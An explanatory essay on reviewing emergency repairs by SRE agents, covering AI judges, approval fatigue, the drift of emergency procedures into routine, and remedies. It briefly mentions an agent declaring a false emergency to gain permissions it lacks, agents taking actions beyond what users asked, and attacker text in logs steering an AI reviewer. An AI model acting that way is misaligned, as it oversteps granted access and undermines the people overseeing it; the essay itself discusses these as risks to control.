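Google uses a language model to judge whether the agent investigated sensibly, because a simple program can't do this. The model (an "LLM-as-a-judge") compares AI Operator's reasoning and use of tools with those of human experts. Malesevic and Heiser give an example in which AI Operator misdiagnosed an incident and failed to fix it. The judge then wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

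Google needs reliable reference answers for this, and sorts its data into three grades. Human experts have verified the Gold data. Software generates the Silver data, which Google calibrates against the Gold data and holds to a minimum quality. The Bronze data comes from simple automatic labelling. Errors in the Bronze labels can make an agent's score wrong, so Google keeps selecting a varied sample of incidents for people to check. This lets it estimate how often the agent is right, not just how often it matches an imperfect label.

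The online shop could test an AI reviewer in much the same way. Suppose the reviewer passes 900 of 1,000 repairs. People then examine 100 of those 900, chosen at random, and find six bad ones. That suggests about 54 bad repairs among the 900, although with such a small sample the true number could be from about 20 to 110. The shop should also check some of the repairs the reviewer rejected, to find out how much time false alarms waste.

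SREGym's grader nearly always agreed with a human expert, but it could compare each diagnosis with the known cause. After a real outage, the cause may still be in dispute when the review begins. Malesevic and Heiser don't report how often Google's judge is wrong.

The AI reviewer also needs some independence from the agent. For program code, Malesevic and Heiser require the AI that writes it to be strictly isolated from the AI that tests or reviews it, so that one doesn't pass its biases to the other. The same should apply to repairs. An AI reviewer that starts with the agent's persuasive summary may just agree with it, so it should read the system logs and form a view of what happened before comparing that view with the summary. Since a log can contain text from an attacker, the reviewer should only be able to close a routine case or pass it to a person.

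### What a person should still read in full

AI-assisted review makes sense for repairs that are common, narrow and easy to reverse. A person should read the whole record in these cases:

- The repair deleted data, moved money or sent messages to customers, because a mistake there may need a remedy that no software can choose.
- Somebody or something changed permissions, logging, alerts or the review rules. These changes can hide others.
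- The session involved a last-resort account or borrowed credentials.
- The log is incomplete, or differs from the approved plan or from the agent's summary.
- The fault was new, or the agent needed more than one attempt.
- The borrower read sensitive personal data that the repair didn't obviously require.

If a tenth of 1,500 sessions fall into these groups, reading them takes 50 hours. The shop should also read a random sample of the rest. A sample of 60 sessions takes another 20 hours, which brings the total to 70 hours, compared with 500 for reading every session.

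The sample measures how well the automatic review works, but will miss most individual abuses. If five improper sessions were hidden among the 1,282 that the conglomerate's software closed, a random sample of 100 would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. Random reading also helps deter abuse by people. Mastering SAP points out that the review is partly meant to make firefighters aware that somebody will look at their work. A dishonest employee who knew the rules for automatic closure could stay within them, but couldn't know which sessions a controller would pick at random.

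A good model may well review routine logs at least as well as a tired controller reading 210 of them, which is why a person shouldn't read them all. A person should decide the listed cases because they often involve judging what the company should tolerate, such as whether a look at patient records was justified, and somebody has to be answerable for that decision.

### Putting the patch back into the source

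Developers keep the official version of a program in a source repository and build each release from it. If an engineer fixes the live copy directly, the repository doesn't change, so the next release can erase a fix that passed every review.

Suppose a shop's checkout fails because it gives the bank only two seconds to answer. At 02:28 an agent raises the limit to ten seconds on the live servers, and payments resume. On Thursday the shop releases a redesigned basket. The repository still has the two-second limit, so the release restores it and the outage returns. The engineers may not connect the outage to the release, because as far as they know they only changed the basket.

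Many companies describe their servers and networks in files, and use software that regularly changes the live systems to match them. This software treats an emergency repair that isn't in the files as an error, and may remove it within minutes. An agent that then detects the fault again could repeat the repair, and the two programs could keep undoing each other's work until somebody noticed.

A rollback has the opposite problem. In the original checkout example, the agent restored the previous configuration, but the faulty one is still in the repository. Unless somebody corrects or removes it there, the next release will bring it back.

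The change review is a good time to catch this. The records of the state before and after the repair show exactly what changed, so an agent can prepare the same change for the repository while people still remember the incident. It can also open a ticket and assign it to somebody. According to Malesevic and Heiser, Google's command-line assistant already files an incident's follow-up tasks as bugs and assigns them to engineers. The patch should then go through the ordinary review and tests that it skipped at night, and somebody other than the agent should approve it.

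Reviewers may decide to replace the patch. A ten-second limit might be reasonable during an outage but too long for customers on a normal day, and the proper fix could be to retry the payment safely. If a release is due before the replacement is ready, the emergency patch should still go into the repository at once, or the shop has to hold the release. The change record should stay open until a normal release containing the fix, or its replacement, is running in production. Closing it when payments resume would leave nobody responsible for copying the fix into the repository.

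## When the emergency route becomes routine

Reviewers usually examine one emergency at a time. If the online shop's agent restarts the checkout every other night, they may find each time that the restart worked, that the agent did nothing else with its access and that the record is complete. Even so, the shop may come to depend on an emergency procedure to keep its checkout running.

### How an exception becomes a habit

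Suppose the checkout program has a memory leak, so it slowly fills its server's memory and stops after about three days. The first time it stops, payments fail at night until an engineer restarts it under the emergency procedure. The review finds nothing wrong with the restart. Finding the leak would take a developer two weeks, and the fix would then have to wait for normal approval.

The second restart is easier to justify because the first one worked. After four or five, the team stops waiting for payments to fail and restarts the program whenever its memory is 90% full. The team now treats high memory use as an emergency, not just failed payments, and has probably never discussed the change.

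The emergency route is more likely to become routine when the normal route is slow. InvGate, which sells IT management software, gives the example of a change board that meets once every two months. People who need a change may start calling every request an emergency to avoid the wait.

### What Diane Vaughan found at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of process the normalisation of deviance. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets were meant to keep hot gas from escaping. Engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them, and NASA launched at 36°F.

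Vaughan expected to find that NASA managers had knowingly broken the rules, but records in the National Archives changed her mind, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it. Engineers could examine the shuttle's seals only after a flight, so they studied the damage, made a repair and watched the next shuttle return safely. Because the repairs seemed to work, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Reviewers compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the amount of damage they accepted rose a little each time. Vaughan (2015) concludes in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the Challenger launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct.

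NASA's reviews helped to loosen the limit on what was acceptable, because reviewers used each decision to justify accepting a little more the next time. Reviews of emergency changes can have the same effect. If 20 reviews of checkout restarts have found no problem, the next reviewer can reasonably expect the same result and may not ask why the checkout still needs restarting.

Researchers have found similar drift in hospitals. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* describes how staff may report failing equipment or skipped safety procedures, but the poor practice continues and becomes normal if no patient is harmed. *Adverse Moral Selection* summarises earlier work on serious departures from medical standards that lasted for years, typically because staff were under pressure to perform and rarely out of malice.

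A restart is far less dangerous than a shuttle launch, and a company may sensibly decide to restart a leaky program every night instead of repairing it. It should then approve the nightly restart once, as a standard change, and record that it accepts the leak. With drift, the company ends up with much the same nightly restarts, but nobody has decided to accept the leak.

### Drift is different from evasion

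A developer who calls a new discount page an emergency so it can go live before the weekend is deliberately evading the normal procedure. Evasion often leaves a discrepancy, such as an emergency request with no related incident or a production change that matches no ticket. An auditor can find these discrepancies by comparing the records.

Emergency access may drift into routine use without leaving any discrepancy in the records. Each restart could have a ticket, an alert and an honest explanation, and everyone involved could believe that it qualified as an emergency. Somebody would have to review a month of records together to notice that 40 of them describe the same restart. Disciplining whoever approved the 40th would be unfair, since they applied the same standard as everyone before them.

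An agent can also come to use the emergency route routinely without any motive to evade controls. It has to restore the service, it can restart the checkout, and the restart works. An agent could also evade controls, for example by declaring an emergency to get a permission it lacks, but a company that watches only for evasion will miss an agent that uses the emergency route hundreds of times while following its instructions.

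### What agents add

An engineer who sees a minor alert at 23:00 may leave it until morning because she would lose an hour of sleep dealing with it. An agent can easily respond to every alert, so small faults that used to correct themselves, or that people put up with, now lead to emergency changes.

An agent also doesn't get tired of making the same repair. An engineer who has to restart the checkout four nights in a row will complain to the developers, and her complaint often gets the leak fixed. If the agent does the restarts, she sleeps through them and the developers don't hear about the problem.

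Companies tend to judge these systems by how quickly they restore service, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues do with two of Google's diagnostic tools. A restart does well on that measure, but finding the leak that caused the outage takes two weeks and doesn't end the outage any sooner. There is also commercial pressure, because Google wants to keep its operating costs steady while its developers work up to four times as fast.

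Past repairs can also influence later ones. Google's AI Operator reasons from examples of how human experts successfully investigated similar incidents. If the experts always restarted a service, the agent may do the same. It also finishes its work when the alert clears, so a restart that only hides the fault for three days can look like a success.

### Approvers learn to click yes

Requiring a person to approve each restart may not prevent drift, because people who approve many requests start to pay less attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, whose users may have to answer hundreds of requests in one session.

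For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. People may not notice or admit their own carelessness, so the real shares could be higher. But 76.6% said they check a request more carefully if it would let the agent write, delete or gain more privileges. Many people apparently save their attention for requests that look dangerous, so they may not look closely at a restart they have seen 40 times.

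In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Anthropic accepts that most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove fatigue. An Anthropic test, described on the blog of the software vendor Hyrax, is better evidence. The testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even early on, they missed roughly five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

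An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, which supports a feature that lets a classifier replace most manual approvals. The result may well be right, but such a classifier wouldn't stop drift, because it looks for dangerous commands and no single restart of the checkout is dangerous.

Approval requests often leave out what the approver needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. One command ran a set-up script, which looks routine but could do anything. A request to restart the checkout is clearer, but it should also include the number of the open bug and the fact that this is the 40th restart this month. These details take almost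 no effort to add, and they show the approver that the restart is part of a pattern.

Habitual approval can also lead to an agent being given more freedom. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. If the shop let its agent act alone after 100 approvals in a row, it would be basing that decision partly on its approvers' fatigue.

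### How common emergency changes are

Sound public figures are scarce. Audit reports, such as the Florida Auditor General's, more often describe missing controls than count emergencies.

The best figures on emergency changes come from *Implementing technology change*, a report by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. The report covers more than a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Over 33,000 were emergency changes, which the FCA puts at 3–5% of the total, though the share was almost 20% at some firms. In an earlier pilot with four firms, the average was 7.5%.

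A high share of emergency changes can have causes other than staff abusing the procedure. The FCA found a link between emergency changes and old technology, so a firm at 20% may have systems that break more often. Firms may also define an emergency differently. The figures are from 2019, so they can't show how SRE agents affect the rate.

About 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly less than the 1.6% for all changes. This could mean engineers take more care in an emergency. The FCA also suggests that staff may not have recorded a new incident when a fix went wrong, because one was already open.

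### Five ways to measure emergency use

The IIA suggests that managers track the number of emergency changes, the number of changes that circumvent the procedure and the share of time that staff spend on unplanned work. To detect drift, a company also needs to know whether the same emergency keeps coming back. The following measures can each mislead if a company relies on one alone:

| Measure | How to calculate it each month | How it can mislead |
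|---|---|---|
| Emergency share | Emergency changes ÷ all changes | It falls if staff relabel emergencies, even if nothing else improves |
| Share reclassified at review | Emergencies that reviewers decide weren't urgent ÷ emergencies they reviewed | Zero may mean that staff judge well or that reviewers never object |
| Repeats | How often the same fix answered the same cause | A wrong diagnosis can hide a repeat |
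| Minutes of elevated access | Total time for which emergency access was active | An agent can do a great deal in one minute |
| Overdue reviews | Reviews past their deadline ÷ reviews due | It falls if reviewers sign records without reading them |

Repeated emergency changes for the same cause are the best sign that the emergency route is becoming routine, because a cause that recurs every three days is no longer unexpected. Agents often misdiagnose faults, so the team should also count how often each component gets the same fix, whatever cause the agent gives. Otherwise, an agent that blamed the same fault on memory on Monday and the network on Thursday would appear to have repaired two different faults.

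### From 5% to 44%

Suppose the shop makes 400 changes a month, and 20 of them (5%) are emergencies. It then gives an agent permission to restart services, and the agent adds 280 emergency restarts a month. The shop now has 300 emergencies among 680 changes, or 44%.

Some of this increase may be harmless. Engineers may have restarted services before without recording it, in which case the shop now has better records. But 240 of the agent's restarts repeat one of six known fixes, so the shop could have predicted most of them.

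The shop can approve those six fixes in advance and count them as standard changes, or it can remove the faults that make them necessary:

| Situation | All changes | Emergencies | Emergency share | Repeat restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 400 | 20 | 5% | Not counted |
| With the agent | 680 | 300 | 44% | 240 |
| Six fixes become standard changes | 680 | 60 | 9% | 240 |
| Six faults removed | 440 | 60 | 14% | 0 |

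Reclassifying the restarts lowers the emergency share to 9%, but the services still fail just as often. Removing the faults is better for customers but results in a share of 14%, because the total number of changes also falls. A manager who looked only at the emergency share would therefore prefer reclassification.

The average recovery time is misleading in the same way. If each of the 240 repeats takes five minutes and each of the other 60 emergencies takes an hour, the average is 16 minutes. Once the shop removes the six faults that cause the repeats, the average rises to 60 minutes, even though there are 240 fewer failures.

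The restarts also keep the agent's emergency role active for much of the month. If each restart activates the role for 15 minutes and no periods overlap, 280 restarts keep it active for 70 hours, about a tenth of the month. With a 60-minute window, the total is 280 hours, or 39% of the month. An attacker who gained control of the agent at a random moment would then have a good chance of finding the role active, so the shop would lose much of the benefit of not giving the agent standing access.

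### Remedies and their costs

The quickest remedy is a faster normal route for familiar repairs. The shop can pre-approve each of the six fixes for a named service, with a maximum number of uses and an expiry date. Somebody should examine each fix carefully first, since 40 approvals from tired reviewers are weak evidence that it is safe. The list also needs regular review, because a restart that was safe last year may interrupt payments after the developers redesign the checkout. The North Carolina State Auditor found that the state's IT department hadn't done the required annual review of its pre-approved changes, and warned that this could make systems less reliable.

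People may not decide in advance even when they have the chance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group saw about 11 requests, compared with 18 for a group that had to approve every action. Yet about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead in the group that set rules, compared with about 40% in the other, and most went ahead because somebody approved them.

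Engineers might behave differently, and the groups' procedures differed in several ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who get fewer requests will read them more carefully. The shop should decide how to handle each of the six fixes instead of leaving them all at "ask".

Only removing the fault ends the repeated restarts, but that takes developers away from other work. Restarts are easy to tolerate because each does little harm. If each restart interrupts a service for 30 to 60 seconds, 240 restarts a month add up to two to four hours of interruption. Knowing that total would give developers a reason to fix the fault. A repair can carry its own risks, though, particularly in old systems. The FCA notes that failed attempts to replace old technology caused several of the worst technology incidents at financial firms over the previous ten years.

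If the shop set a quota of 30 emergencies a month, its agent would use them up in about three days, and nobody could declare another if payments failed on the 20th. People would soon find ways round the rule, perhaps by waiting too long to declare an emergency, calling it a normal change or making the repair without recording it. InvGate warns against discouraging emergency changes when a company needs them.

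A limit on emergency changes is safer if reaching it prompts questions but never blocks a repair. The organization should also compare the changes in production with its tickets to find any that went unrecorded. If recorded emergencies fall from 60 to 30 while unrecorded changes rise from five to 35, the limit has hidden emergencies without reducing them.

A separate restart budget for each fault would work even better. After the third restart for the same fault within 30 days, the system could open a ticket for the service's owner, with a deadline to repair the fault or formally accept it. The six faults would produce six tickets. Waking an engineer for every later restart would mean more than 200 calls a month, and she would soon be approving them with little attention.

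The shop can also stop the agent from acting alone when reviews are overdue. For example, if reviews of its restarts are more than a week late, the agent would need approval for every further restart until the reviewers caught up. This would prevent it from making hundreds of changes that nobody has examined. Claude Code similarly returns to manual approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

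However, customers would face longer outages because reviewers were late. In the checkout example, waiting for the engineer's approval added about eleven minutes to the outage. The rule also sends more requests to people who may already have too much to do, and gives reviewers a reason to sign records unread so that the agent can work alone again. The shop should therefore restrict the agent only for the type of repair with overdue reviews, warn the reviewers a few days beforehand and recheck a few of the reviews they sign.

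### Stricter gates or faster ones

People who want stricter gates argue that emergency changes skip checks that exist for good reasons, so companies should make these changes hard to get approved. Joe the IT Guy reminds approvers that the best answer to an urgent request at 3 a.m. may be "No". The FCA's data offers some support, since firms whose change governance had been in place for more than a year had a smaller share of changes that caused incidents. Participants in its workshops also wanted stringent control of emergency changes.

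The opposing view is that people bypass approval because it is slow, so if a small correction takes two months to approve, making emergencies harder to declare will only encourage them to look for another way round. This argument is common in DevOps, an approach in which the same team often writes and runs the software and releases small changes frequently. The FCA's data also offers some support for it, because firms that made smaller, more frequent releases generally had fewer failures. Change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they examined, and at some firms the board rejected none all year, which makes it hard to see what customers gained from the wait.

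These figures don't settle the matter for either side. The main sample had only 23 firms, and the FCA measured correlations. Well-run firms may have both stable governance and frequent releases. A board that rejects nothing may still have made people prepare their proposals better. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA considered the sample too small to be conclusive.

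Much of the disagreement disappears if a company considers how strict a check is separately from how long people wait for it. A strict automated test can take five minutes, and a board that approves everything can take two months. An agent can prepare a request and run the tests within minutes, so most of the delay for a small change is usually spent waiting for a person to review it. Shortening that wait should come first, because it removes a legitimate reason for using the emergency route. The company can still be strict about who may declare an emergency.

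A faster route won't prevent every kind of drift, however. Even if the shop could approve a corrected checkout program in an hour, a developer would still need two weeks to find the leak, while a restart takes a minute. The shop can find out which problem it has by measuring how long its small normal changes wait for approval. If they wait ten days, it should shorten the wait. If they wait an hour and the restarts continue, it needs to give a developer two weeks to find the leak.
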